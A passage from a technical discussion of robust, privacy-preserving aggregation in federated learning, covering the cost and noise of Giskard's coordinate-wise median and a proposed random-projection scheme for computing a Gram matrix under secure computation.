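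Giskard handles far more participants than any filter discussed so far, but it uses a coordinate-wise median, so its worst-case error still grows with √d. The number of calculations also grows with the size of the model. Finding each coordinate's median between −1 and 1 to within 0.001 takes 11 counts, so a model with a million parameters needs 11 million counts per round.

Maintaining the same level of privacy also requires more noise as the number of coordinates grows. In Giskard's formula, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of √(N/2ρ), where N is the number of counts per coordinate and ρ is the privacy budget, which is smaller for stronger protection. If a total budget of 1 is split across a million coordinates, the standard deviation is about 2,300. With a million participants, this is about 0.2% of the total, but with 10,000 participants it is 23%.

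Running a strong filter on full vectors inside the same kind of secure computation would be much harder. The Gram matrix for 100 clients and a million parameters requires about 5 billion multiplications of hidden numbers, which require the committee members to communicate. Touat and colleagues point out that adding hidden numbers, or multiplying them by public constants, requires no communication.

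A random projection uses only these less demanding operations, so a committee could compress the hidden updates to about 1,250 numbers each before computing the Gram matrix. This would reduce the number of demanding multiplications to about 6 million. The committee would have to choose the random matrix after the clients had committed to their updates, since an attacker who knew the matrix could design an update that looked harmless after compression. It could reveal only the Gram matrix, which shows how similar the clients' updates are but not what they contain. These figures are rough estimates for one possible design, not results from a working system.
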